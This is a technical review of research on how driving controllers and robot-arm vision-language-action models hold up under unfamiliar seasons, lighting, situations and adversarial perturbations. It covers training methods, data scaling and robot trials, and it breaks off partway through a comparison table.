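The test covered only steering along a road in one simulator, and each network saw one small image at a time. A controller with a memory of earlier frames might stay on course when one frame is confusing, and a controller that also has to brake for pedestrians can fail in other ways.

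### Later tests with larger networks

No one seems to have repeated the autumn and night comparison with adversarially trained networks. The closest follow-up, *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2022), was by largely the same team and used only standard training. The team trained 21 network designs on summer and winter drives and tested them in VISTA in autumn, in spring and at night, with 200 runs per condition.

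In this study, the team took more care with training. They searched for the best learning rate and regularisation for each design, and randomly varied the brightness, saturation and hue of the training images. They also trained the networks to recover from bad positions. All the designs then drove about equally well in summer and winter, but unseen conditions disrupted driving with every design. Unfamiliar seasons and light are therefore a problem for well-tuned standard networks too, and random changes to colour and brightness during training did not remove it.

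In 2022, the team suggested that more diverse data might matter more than the design of the network. The 2024 conference version, *Overparametrization helps offline-to-online generalization of closed-loop control from pixels* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues), instead identified scale as the strongest factor in driving under a shift. If that is right, the adversarial training study may understate how well networks can drive at night, because it used small ones. Adversarial training might still be harmful in larger networks, because a larger standard network would improve as well.

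Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, applied adversarial training to much more complex driving systems. The two systems, UniAD and VAD, use several cameras to track other road users, map the road and plan a path. Training UniAD on a single pass through the data took a whole day, so the team started from networks that had already learned to drive and trained them further against attacks.

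The researchers compared ordinary adversarial training with their own method, which also perturbs the signals passed between parts of the system and adjusts the weight of each part's loss during training. The table gives the average distance, in metres, between the planned path and the recorded one over the next three seconds. The attack is an iterated ℓ∞ attack similar to I-FGSM.

| System | Training | Error on unaltered images | Error under attack |
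|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Standard | 1.08 | 2.43 |
| UniAD | Ordinary adversarial (ℓ∞) | 1.46 | 2.00 |
| UniAD | Zhang and colleagues' method | 1.28 | 1.72 |
| VAD | Standard | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| VAD | Ordinary adversarial (ℓ∞) | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| VAD | Zhang and colleagues' method | 1.08 | 0.89 |

Adversarial training increased the error on unaltered images in both UniAD and VAD, so the loss of ordinary skill isn't limited to small steering networks. For VAD, ordinary adversarial training did worse than standard training even under attack. The new method increased the error on unaltered images less than ordinary adversarial training did, which suggests that better training methods can recover part of the loss. But its error was still 19% higher than standard training's for UniAD and 48% higher for VAD.

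These errors are open-loop, but Zhang and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests in CARLA, where their method made driving more resilient to corrupted images. This is some evidence for adversarial training, but the corruptions were synthetic, and among image classifiers, robustness to simulated corruptions was only weakly related to robustness on new photographs. Zhang and colleagues also did not test a system in a season or light missing from its training data.

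## How much of the problem more varied training data solves

The controllers that failed in autumn and at night had trained on neither, and training data that included more conditions would have many combinations to cover. Two types of scene (rural and urban), four seasons, three kinds of weather (dry, rain and snow), two times of day and two kinds of road user (cars and animals) make 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations, or slightly fewer without rarities such as snow in summer. If each of the five factors had ten levels, to allow for dusk, drizzle and half-bare trees, there would be 100,000 combinations.

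The number of the 96 conditions that a team must record depends on how well the controller can combine what it has learned. If it needs examples of every combination, the team must record all 96. If it only needs examples of every pair of levels, such as autumn with night and night with rain, 12 well-chosen conditions are enough. If it needs examples of each level just once, four conditions are enough, one for each season, as long as they also include both scenes, all three kinds of weather, both times of day and both kinds of road user.

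### Changing up to three factors at once

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf tested controllers against these five factors in VISTA, the simulator that builds its images from recorded drives. They trained their main controllers only on rural roads on dry summer days, with other cars present. Of the 95 other combinations of factors, 8 differ from the training condition in one factor, 24 in two, 34 in three and 29 in four or five. The results for these controllers cover 15 of the 95: five that differ in one factor, seven in two and three in three.

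Going from rural to urban roads lowered the score by about 31 points on average, and so did going from day to night. Summer to spring cost 15 points, while summer to autumn and cars to animals cost about 10 each. The type of controller made a large difference:

| Controller | Training condition | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100% | 41% | 41% | 39% | 7 ms |
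| Plain transformer | 100% | 63% | 56% | 49% | 17 ms |
| Transformer with 16 frames | 61% | 61% | 46% | 37% | 17 ms |
| Transformer on DINO features | – | 86% | 82% | 85% | 40 ms |
| Transformer on CLIP features | – | 87% | 85% | 89% | 67 ms |
| Transformer on BLIP-2 features | 100% | 89% | 88% | 90% | 2,355 ms |

DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 are foundation models, large networks trained on huge general collections of images (for CLIP and BLIP-2, images with text). Mallak and Maalouf froze these models' weights and trained only a small transformer to drive using the features the models extract. These controllers averaged about 82% or more no matter how many factors changed, while the plain transformer fell from 100% to 49%.

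The general image collections very probably contained many streets at night and trees in autumn, so the system had probably learned from night scenes even though the driving data had none. On this reading, the result shows that ordinary pictures, which are far cheaper to collect than drives, can provide much of the coverage, not that a controller can do without it.

The drawback of the three foundation-model controllers is that they are slow. At 30 frames per second, a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds, and none of them can keep up. A simulator can pause until they respond, but on the road, a car using BLIP-2 and travelling at 15 metres per second would cover 35 metres between decisions.

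Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026), in *See Less, Drive Better*, reduced this computation by extracting BLIP-2 features for only a random selection of image patches in each frame. Their controller ran 2.4 times as fast and did 6.2% better on average in unfamiliar conditions. They argue that the features of different patches overlap heavily, which makes a controller prone to rely on spurious correlations between them, and that omitting patches at random stops it from depending on any particular one.

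Memory was of limited use. The transformer that received 16 frames lost almost nothing at the first change, but it reached only 61% in the training condition. Adversarially trained classifiers showed the same pattern on video, where they started lower and dropped less.

### What lies behind the averages

The foundation-model controllers did slightly better with three changes than with two. Mallak and Maalouf take this as a sign that some changes partly offset each other, but the choice of test conditions is a simpler explanation. Two of the BLIP-2 controller's 15 scores are far below the rest: 60.6% on urban roads on dry summer days, and 63.6% on the same roads with animals. The first test involves one change and the second involves two, so neither affects the average for three changes. Without these two scores, the average falls from 96% with one change to 92% with two and 90% with three.

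The controller scored higher on urban roads at night (84.8%) than by day (60.6%), which is the strangest result in the study. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting restores clear edges. However, it also scored higher on urban roads in daytime rain (80.7%) than in dry daytime conditions, and street lamps don't help by day. Each condition has its own recordings, so the dry daytime ones may just have had sharper bends or narrower streets.

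Performance fell by 31 points when the shift was from day to night, but by 67 when it was from night to day. The divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is the same in both directions, but the bound only limits the error, so the actual errors can differ. The starting season also mattered. Performance in spring fell by 15 points when the shift was from summer and by 85 when it was from autumn.

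The figures also come from different controllers. A drop from autumn to spring can only be measured on a controller trained in autumn, and the one that Mallak and Maalouf describe had learned from a single recorded drive. The averages for leaving summer probably include the foundation-model controllers, which lost little. The 85-point drop may therefore be due more to how little that controller had learned than to the change to spring.

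None of the 15 conditions combines autumn with night. The nearest evidence comes from controllers that trained on spring or autumn days and then drove on summer nights. They lost 81 and 69 points, far more than the average for night alone, though they too had trained on few drives.

The drives were also very short, at 200 steps and 30 frames per second. That is 6.7 seconds, or 100 metres at 15 metres per second. If the risk stays constant, a controller that completes 92% of such drives, in line with the BLIP-2 controller's score on rural summer nights, has about a 47% chance (0.92⁹) of lasting a minute, which is nine drives. Even a controller that completes 99% has less than a 1% chance of lasting an hour. Short drives also leave little time for mistakes to compound.

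### What extra recordings added

Mallak and Maalouf report that the plain transformer's average score outside its training condition was 45.4% with five recorded spring drives and 57.2% with 14 summer drives. A controller trained on five summer drives scored 52.4%, so the extra drives account for only about five points of the roughly 12-point difference.

Training on a single autumn drive gave 51.5%, almost as much as training on five summer drives. Mallak and Maalouf conclude that well-chosen data can partly make up for having less of it. That is plausible, but each controller faced a somewhat different set of unfamiliar conditions, so a difference of a few points means little.

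They also recommend training on snowy winter data where only one factor is likely to change, because a controller trained on it averaged 98% when one factor changed. Of the 16 conditions in their main results, only a snowy winter day with animals instead of cars differs from the training condition by a single factor, so the recommendation may rest on one mild change. When two factors changed, the winter controller averaged 49%.

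The most useful comparison adds whole conditions to the BLIP-2 controller's training data:

| Test condition | Trained on rural summer days | Rural nights added | Rural nights and urban days added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, autumn, day | 96.6% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Rural, snowy winter, day | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| Rural, summer, night, animals | 86.2% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Urban, summer, day | 60.6% | 70.1% | in training |
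| Urban, summer, day, animals | 63.6% | – | 87.5% |
| Urban, summer, rainy day | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| Urban, summer, night | 84.8% | 89.2% | – |

Adding rural nights to the training data raised the score on urban days from 60.6% to 70.1%. Night drives in the country seem unlikely to help in a city by day unless variety of any kind makes a controller less dependent on the details of one setting. Adding the same drives lowered the score on rural nights with animals, where one would expect them to help most. With 100 drives per condition, either change could be due to chance.

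The effect of adding urban days is clearer. The score on urban days with animals was 24 points higher than after training on rural summer days alone, and the score in urban rain was 14 points higher than after training on rural days and nights. The score in snow fell by about five points. Extra recordings helped most in conditions that closely resembled them.

### New situations instead of new scenery

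Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, got a more pessimistic result with controllers that already drive in traffic. They built 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 metres, in the CARLA simulator. One route in each pair contains a familiar situation from CARLA's standard scenarios. The other has the same road and traffic but one change, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. Any difference in score therefore comes from the change, not from a harder road. This isn't guaranteed in the VISTA study.

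All seven learned models did worse on the changed routes. Their success rates fell by about 15 percentage points on average, a relative drop of 22.8%. SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. A hand-written program with full access to the simulator's data completed 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them were possible to complete.

The size of the drop depended on what the change required of the driver. For the four strongest models, the average losses on a score that combines success with driving quality were:

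| What changed | Example | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Something irrelevant to the drive | Roadworks in the opposite lane | 4% |
| The look of something to brake for | An animal crossing instead of a pedestrian | 7% |
| The look or layout of an obstacle to steer around | An unfamiliar object in the lane | 34% |
| The behaviour needed | Waiting at a completely blocked road | 54% |

Several failures look like clear cases of reliance on spurious features. PlanT 2.0, one of the seven models, receives the exact position of every object from the simulator and uses no camera. It scored 100 on standard roadworks but 0 after Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. It also swerved around a harmless mailbox that stood where a cone might have been. Cones had accompanied lane changes so reliably in training that the model apparently never learned to check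 whether something was in its way.

TransFuser++, which combines a camera with a laser scanner, scored 33 on standard roadworks and 0 on roadworks without the warning sign. When a wall with a photograph of a road on it blocked the lane, the four strongest models all fell from about 100 to 0, even though TransFuser++'s laser scanner could detect the wall.

### Why both studies can be right

The VISTA controllers only had to follow the road, so a controller that can still find the road in a new season needs no new behaviour. Good visual features can solve most of that problem. In *Fail2Drive*, the worst failures came when the situation required a new action. Better features can help a controller recognise a blocked road, but they don't make it stop and wait for a minute.

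When Gerstenecker and colleagues changed only the appearance of something the controller had to brake for, the average loss was 7%. This roughly agrees with the VISTA study, where the BLIP-2 controller lost about 12 points across 15 unfamiliar conditions. However, *Fail2Drive* doesn't test new seasons or darkness, and the VISTA drives involved no roadworks or blocked roads.

Another difference is that the VISTA study froze its foundation models, whereas developers usually train a vision-language model further on driving data, which may erase some of its general knowledge. *FROST-Drive* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recordings of rare events from the robotaxi company Waymo. With the same image network, the frozen version's planned paths scored 8.17 out of 10 and the further-trained version's scored 8.13. Over five seconds, the frozen version's paths were an average of 1.88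 metres from the reference path, compared with 2.19 metres for the further-trained version.

Freezing therefore helped a little in this open-loop test, but the gap is probably too small to explain SimLingo's drop. PlanT 2.0 is stronger evidence that image features aren't the main cause, because it uses no images and its success rate still dropped from 85% to 58%.

### How driving improves with more data

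Neither study used data on an industrial scale. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained on up to 4 million recorded demonstrations, about 30,000 hours of driving. On recorded test drives, the distance between the planned and actual paths followed a power law, proportional to

$$X^{-0.188}$$

where X is the number of demonstrations. Each doubling of the data cuts the error by about 12%, and halving the error takes 40 times as much data. Closed-loop results were less regular. Scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

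Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, saw returns diminish even faster. They trained camera-based networks at NVIDIA on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries, and fitted a curve with a floor that no amount of data can lower:

$$E(x) = \varepsilon_\infty + \beta x^{c}$$

Here x is the number of hours, E is the error at the end of a three-second path, and c is about −0.4. Starting from 8,192 hours, reducing E by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and reducing it by 5% would take about 273,000 more. The fitted curve levels off at an error only about 7% below the one already reached.

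That floor is specific to one network. A larger network matched the smaller one's best error with about 3,000 hours of training data. In closed-loop simulation, however, the distance driven between failures stopped improving after 256 hours of data, at about one kilometre. This was on motorways with little traffic, where the car mainly had to stay in its lane. Neither altered training images nor a larger planning module helped. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to compounding errors.

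Waymo's results give more support to scaling up. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving and enlarged the network and the data together. As training used more computing power, closed-loop failures kept falling along a power law towards a fixed minimum. Closed-loop performance improved along with open-loop performance, and they suspect that earlier studies found no such link because those studies compared models of different designs.

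However, Waymo's networks received a list of roads, traffic lights and moving objects from a separate perception system, rather than camera images. If that system works at night, the list looks much the same as by day. A better planner can't recover the edge of the road if the perception system misses it. The result therefore suggests that more data and computing improve decisions in traffic, but it doesn't show how much they help a camera-based controller in the dark.

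More data may not remove shortcuts either. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, also trained controllers on lists of objects. The controllers that copied human driving stopped improving much after about 20,000 scenes. The researchers used simple classifiers to read each network's predictions of other vehicles' paths from its internal signals. More data helped the networks ignore distant vehicles, but in near-collisions they still registered the dangerous vehicle too late. They also drove worse when the researchers removed other cars at random, which should have made driving easier.

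### What this implies for rare conditions

Ordinary driving data contains few examples of uncommon conditions occurring together. In Naumann and colleagues' data, 9% of the driving was at night and 5% was on snow or ice. If the two were independent, 0.45% of the driving would be both. The full 8,192 hours would then contain 737 hours of driving at night and 410 on snow or ice, but only 37 on snow or ice at night. Collecting another 37 hours without seeking out those conditions would take another 8,192 hours of driving.

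The benefit would barely change an average score. If the error on icy nights started at the average and then fell by half, the overall error would fall by about 0.2%. A curve fitted to the overall error can therefore level off while performance in rare conditions could still improve a great deal, and it can keep falling while performance in those conditions does not improve.

Targeted collection requires much less new data. Zheng and colleagues chose a scenario with poor results, joining a main road from a side road, and raised its share of a fixed total of 2 million demonstrations. Increasing the number of examples from 643 to 2,569 cut the error in that scenario by about a quarter. Their power law implies that the same improvement in the average error would take about 4.5 times as much data overall, or 7 million more demonstrations instead of 1,926. These results were open-loop and concerned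 merging rather than seasonal change, but the data savings should be similar for any condition that a team can identify and go out to record.

Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, worked out a way to divide a recording budget between several conditions. They model the gain from n clips of type i as

$$\Delta U_i(n) = a_i\left(1 - e^{-n/\tau_i}\right)$$

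where $a_i$ is the most that this type can ever add to the driving score and $\tau_i$ sets how quickly its benefit runs out. Small trial runs give both numbers, and the method then repeatedly picks the next clip from whichever type promises the largest gain. With clips from four cities, it began with Boston and Singapore, moved on to Pittsburgh as their returns fell, and used Las Vegas last. It matched random selection with over 80% fewer clips.

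In the same test, choosing the clips for which the network's predictions were least certain did worse than choosing at random. *PAD* (2026) likewise warns that a complex scene isn't necessarily useful for training.

Dimlioglu and colleagues' method values training clips only by their effect on test results, so if all the test drives are by day, night clips count only for what they add to daytime driving. The trial runs also need some clips of every type, so the method can't estimate the value of clips from a season before anyone has recorded some. Generated scenes can fill some gaps. *FPD-Drive* (2026) describes adding 158,800 of them to its training data, nearly all showing turns, which are too rare in ordinary recordings.

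Teams may not have to record every combination, though. Zheng and colleagues left two of their 23 scenario types out of training, including edging around an obstacle at high speed. With 50,000 demonstrations, the network did worse on the missing types than on similar ones it had seen. With 2 million, the gap had nearly closed, and the network did better on the high-speed obstacles than on some familiar scenarios. It had apparently combined fast driving with edging around obstacles slowly, both of which were in its training data.

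An autumn night differs from an autumn day in more than brightness, so camera-based controllers may not be able to combine light and season in this way. Researchers could test this in VISTA by training one controller on autumn days and summer nights, training another on those conditions plus autumn nights, and comparing the two on new autumn nights. If the gap were small, the number of conditions a team must record would be closer to four than to 96.

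## Tests on mobile robots and robot arms

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators and fixed recordings. In 2021, before the autumn and night driving runs, Lechner and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on a physical four-wheeled robot that follows a person.

### Misread gestures

The operator switches the robot on with one gesture and off with another. While it is on, it keeps facing the operator from about a metre away. Two networks control it. A ResNet-50 sorts camera images into "enable", "disable" and "idle", which means no command. A smaller network reads a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances in 541 directions, and chooses one of seven commands: stay still, or go straight, turn left or turn right while driving forwards or backwards.

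Lechner and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and retrained its last few layers on 1,825 gesture images, with FGSM budgets of 0, 1 and 2. They then took the robot through seven scenarios with each version and counted the misread gestures that wrongly switched it on or off:

| Scenario | Budget 0 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving forwards and backwards | 1 | 0 | 5 |
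| Operator in a surgical mask | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Against direct sunlight | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Staying idle | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Coming out of a garage | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Artificial light, idle | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Artificial light, following | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 18 |

Training with a budget of 1 did no visible harm, but a budget of 2 led to nine times as many errors, even though people can't see a change of two steps per pixel. The network had probably become worse at reading gestures in general, since its accuracy on ordinary validation images had fallen from 98.4% to 71.9%. Difficult light was not the main cause, because the three scenarios with direct sun or artificial light account for only 5 of the 18 errors. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the errors occurred evenly across scenarios, and they call such errors transient. The counts fit this conclusion, since 18 errors falling at random on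 seven equally hard scenarios would typically vary about as much.

Adversarial training gave the network little protection. Under attack, it classified only 32.5% of its training images correctly. About 45% of the gesture images are "idle", so a network that always answered "idle" would have done better under any attack. The protection was probably weak because Lechner and colleagues retrained only the last few layers, and the earlier ones, which came from standard training, still passed on the effect of the perturbation. The trial therefore shows how much adversarial training reduced performance when it failed to protect the network, and a better version might have reduced it less.

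### A safety rule that stopped the robot

For the LiDAR network, Lechner and colleagues used safety-domain training meant to prevent forward commands when something is within 20 centimetres of the robot's front. They tested three levels of strictness. At level 1, the rule applies when at least three neighbouring beams measure 20 centimetres or less and all the others measure up to 3 metres. At level 2, one beam measuring 20 centimetres or less is enough. Level 3 keeps that condition and raises the limit for the other beams to 4 metres.

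| Training | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Only the standard network completed every scenario. However, Lechner and colleagues constructed an adversarial scan with a large object 10 centimetres ahead for which its output was to drive forwards. The other networks are mathematically guaranteed not to make this mistake.

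The level 1 network failed when the robot had to drive around boxes and along a narrow hallway. The level 2 network failed in the same two scenarios and at a gate. Both failed only while driving forwards, which fits the prediction in the 2021 paper that errors occur near the edges of the protected regions. Each network got one pass-or-fail result per scenario, so chance could explain the difference between seven passes and five, but not the difference between seven and zero.

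The level 3 network failed even in the simplest scenario, probably because it satisfied the rule by hardly ever choosing to drive forwards. Four of the seven commands are not forward commands, and the data contain about equal numbers of each command, so a network that never drove forwards could be right at most 4/7 of the time, or 57.1%. The level 3 network scored 57.3% on its training data.

Interval bound propagation, the method behind the guarantee, may partly explain why a change as small as raising the limit from 3 metres to 4 has this effect. The method takes the range of possible values for each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range for each unit in the network. It ignores how the units' values are related, so the calculated ranges can be much too wide. Suppose that two units both copy the same beam's reading and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result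 is always 0, but if the beam can measure anything from 0 to 3 metres, the method gives a range of −3 to 3. With a limit of 4 metres, it gives −4 to 4. Training then has to rule out outputs that could never occur, and wider input ranges add more of them.

A hand-written check could enforce the same rule without changing the network, by blocking every forward command while any front beam measures 20 centimetres or less. This is possible because a LiDAR measures distance directly. No one can write a similar check for the pixel values that make up a "disable" gesture, or for the edge of a road under leaves.

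In a 2022 study, Lechner and colleagues retested the LiDAR controller with networks up to 16 times as large. They measured validation accuracy but ran no new robot trials. In the earlier trials, controllers seemed to need more than 80% accuracy to work acceptably on the robot. Standard networks of the original design scored 83% to 85%, but no network with a safety guarantee reached 80%. At level 3, accuracy stayed between 52% and 54% at every size. With a smoother activation function, networks scored only about 53% even at level 1.

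### The gesture retest

The 2022 study also repeated the gesture test with larger networks and better training. This time the researchers retrained all the layers and trained each version five times. They collected 459 new images, making sure none had an accidental link in time or place with the originals. The new images therefore represent a mild natural distribution shift, although the test was open-loop.

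The table gives average accuracy on the new images and accuracy on validation images under an I-FGSM attack with a budget of 8. ViT-Small and ViT-Large are vision transformers with 22 million and 304 million parameters.

| Network | Training | New images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Budget 1 | 86.1% | 18.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Budget 2 | 76.0% | 55.3% |
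| ResNet-50 | Budget 8 | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| ViT-Small | Standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Small | Budget 8 | 41.1% | 43.9% |
| ViT-Large | Standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | Budget 1 | 89.9% | 35.3% |
| ViT-Large | Budget 2 | 89.6% | 67.1% |
| ViT-Large | Budget 8 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| ViT-Large | Budget 8 with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The results for ResNet-50 seem to show a steep trade-off between accuracy and robustness to attack. But adversarial training does not always reduce performance. With weight perturbation and the largest budget, ViT-Large was three points more accurate on new images than after standard training, and more than four times as accurate under attack. Small budgets also improved its accuracy on new images.

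The three-point improvement could be due to chance, because accuracy varied by about that much between training runs. There is stronger evidence that adversarial training no longer reduced accuracy than that it increased it. The large transformer's accuracy was also low with standard training. The model has 304 million parameters and was trained on only about 1,800 images, so it may have overfitted, and adversarial training may have limited this.

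The two most accurate networks overall, ViT-Small and ResNet-50, both had standard training, and no adversarially trained network reached 90% accuracy on the new images. Standard training is therefore still the better choice for a team that expects no attacks. If attacks are expected, adversarial training may well be worthwhile despite the study's overall conclusion against it, because it could raise accuracy under attack from 0.8% to 89.7% while lowering accuracy without attacks by about five points.

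Some of the worst results come from failed training runs rather than a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Of the new images, 41.4% are "idle". ViT-Small scored 41.1% with a budget of 8, and a larger ResNet scored about 41.7% with budgets of 4 and 8. These networks had apparently learned to give nearly the same answer to every image. A network that gives a constant answer is useless, even though no perturbation can change its output. Weight perturbation prevented this kind of failure in ViT-Large but reduced ResNet-50's accuracy at budget 8 from 51.8% to 41.4%.

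### Robot arms in coloured light

Many newer robot arms use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large pretrained network that maps camera images and an instruction to arm movements. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) tested how a spotlight affects such models. They trained SmolVLA, a small open model, on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects.

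Spotlights with random colours, brightness, heights and beam widths cut a robot arm's success on one group of tasks from 81.2% to 15.4%. The researchers also searched for the most harmful spotlight over 300 trials, scoring each by how far the arm strayed from its normal path and whether the task failed. The spotlight they found reduced success to zero without moving any object or directly changing any pixel.

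Watanabe and colleagues then tried broad colour augmentation, randomly changing the hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness of the images during training. The new model succeeded in 77.4% of tasks under random spotlights and 78.8% under the most harmful spotlight, almost as often as in normal light.

The augmented model had achieved this by ignoring colour. When the researchers converted the camera images to greyscale, it still succeeded in 80.1% of tasks, while the original model failed every time. LIBERO rarely requires a robot to distinguish objects of the same shape by colour, so its scores did not show that the model had stopped using colour.

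A test on a real arm did. The arm had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, depending on the instruction. Watanabe and colleagues compared three versions of SmolVLA on this task, with 80 trials each, and on a simpler task with only a red ball, with 40 trials each:

| Training images | Choosing a ball, normal light | Choosing a ball, spotlight | Red ball only, normal light | Red ball only, spotlight |
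|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.8% | 21.3% | 67.5% | 0% |
| All colour properties varied | 48.8% | 37.5% | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| Hue fixed, the rest varied | 95.0% | 88.8% | 85.0% | 67.5% |

In normal light, the model with full colour augmentation succeeded 39 times and grasped the wrong ball 37 times, as expected if it chose between the balls at random. The model trained with the hue kept fixed never grasped the wrong ball in normal light and performed well under the spotlight.

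But the other variations had to be broad. With hue fixed and only modest changes to saturation and brightness, the success rate under the spotlight was 45.0%.

The hue-preserving method raised success at choosing between a red and a pink ball from 65.0% to 82.5%, even though it varies saturation and brightness, which are the main differences between the two colours. This result complicates the idea that a model ignores whatever varies in training. The model may still be able to tell the balls apart because a change in saturation affects both together, so the pink one usually remains paler. After a random rotation of the colour wheel, by contrast, nothing in the image shows which ball was originally red.

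Fixing the hue did not help every model. A larger one, π0.5, succeeded in only 47.5% of the ball-choosing trials without augmentation and 51.3% with augmentation that kept hue fixed. Nearly all its failures came from grasping the wrong ball. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its pretraining had left it poor at distinguishing colours, which may be why preserving hue helped so little.

Watanabe and colleagues use a method they call adversarial training, which changes the saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness of images instead of adding pixel perturbations. Finding the worst settings for each image would take too much computation, so the researchers choose settings at random, and these are usually milder than the worst case. The study therefore tests varied training data rather than adversarial training as the term is used for the driving networks.

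The right variation to use in training depends on the task. For a network that only has to follow a road, the colour of the verge is a spurious feature, and randomly changing the hue of training images should discourage the network from relying on it. A car that also has to obey traffic lights needs colour, and the same training could make it unable to tell red from green.

### Why another benchmark found more resilience to light

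In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the LIBERO tasks in seven ways and found that ten VLA models were relatively resilient to changes in light. Averaged over the models, success still fell by about 30 percentage points under changed light, compared with about 62 when the camera moved and 60 when the arm started in a different position.

The change in lighting also affected some models much more than others. The score of OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters, fell from 76.5% to 4.4%, while the score of a later version, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 97.1% to 85.8%.

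Fei and colleagues attribute much of this difference to a camera on the robot's wrist, which sees the object and gripper close up. OpenVLA has only an outside view. When the researchers trained OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist view, its drop in success grew from 11 points to 27. Three models with wrist cameras still completed 43% to 67% of tasks when the outside view was black, but success was close to zero when both views were black.

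A missing wrist camera probably doesn't explain SmolVLA's failures, because SmolVLA also takes several camera views. The spotlight may have weakened the protection a wrist camera normally gives, because Watanabe and colleagues aimed the light at the centre of the workspace, where the wrist camera is likely to be pointed.

The type of light seems to matter too. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested two of the same models on LIBERO while varying the brightness and direction of the light. OpenVLA succeeded in 64.4% of tasks, compared with 4.4% in LIBERO-Plus, and π0 lost 1.7 points, compared with 14.6. The lights in LIBERO-Plus also varied in colour, as the spotlights did, so coloured light may be especially harmful. The strength of the lighting changes could equally explain the difference, since the studies have no common scale for it. Running the same models under all three sets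 of lights, with and without colour, would show which explanation is right.

A model's "resilience to light" is therefore not fixed. Nightfall mostly changes brightness and contrast, at least until street lamps and headlights come on, so Guo and colleagues' milder results may be the closer comparison in that respect. But none of these simulated tests made the scene so dark that objects were hard to see.

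Fei and colleagues also found apparent robustness that resembles the greyscale result. Rewording the instructions did relatively little harm to most models, largely because they were not using the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well as before on one group of tasks when the researchers removed the instructions altogether. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell to nearly zero, and the models often still went for the original object.

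### When worst-case training helps

Guo and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that worst-case training can help a robot arm. Their method keeps the standard training loss and adds a penalty for errors on altered inputs. The program first chooses a type of alteration, such as noise or a rotated image, then adds a worst-case pixel perturbation with an ℓ∞ budget of 8, found in three steps. A separate penalty covers worst-case errors in the movements the model learns to produce.

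To choose the type of alteration, the program balances the harm that each type has done so far against how rarely it has tried it. At training step n, it picks the type ω with the highest value of

$$r(\omega) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_\omega}}$$

where r(ω) is the recent increase in loss that this type causes, scaled so that types are comparable, $n_\omega$ is the number of times the program has used it, and α is 1. After 100 steps, a type that the program has used 50 times gets a bonus of 0.30, and one that it has used five times gets 0.96. The program therefore keeps returning to harmful alterations without neglecting the others.

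Across 17 kinds of disturbance, this training raised π0's average success from 62.6% to 76.6%. Without any disturbance, success was almost unchanged, at 95.5% compared with 96.0%. On OpenVLA, the average rose from 34.4% to 47.6%. When the researchers instead trained π0 on random input alterations, it averaged 61.8%, slightly worse than with no extra training, so seeking out harmful cases seems to have been important. But the full method differs from random choice in several ways, and no comparison removes only the pixel perturbations, so their share of the gain is unknown.

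*RobustVLA* also includes tests on a real arm, with four tasks and disturbances that included a neon lamp and unfamiliar objects. With 25 demonstrations per task, the method's average success under disturbance was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's. On one task, increasing the number of demonstrations from 25 to 100 raised π0's success from 37.5% to 65.0%, whereas the new method reached 92.5% with 25. When demonstrations are expensive, a better training method can evidently improve success more than several times as much data of the same kind.

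Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, obtained comparable gains without searching for worst cases. They trained VLA models on random disturbances of gradually increasing severity, first to the instructions and then to the images. They then trained the models on unaltered data to restore precision. The table compares the two methods. "Colour jitter" means random changes to properties such as brightness and saturation, and a dash marks a test that Xie and colleagues did not include in the comparison.

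| Disturbance | π0 | π0, Guo and colleagues | π0, Xie and colleagues | OpenVLA | OpenVLA, Guo and colleagues | OpenVLA, Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel noise | 51.4% | 93.8% | 81.3% | 0.8% | 60.9% | 1.0% |
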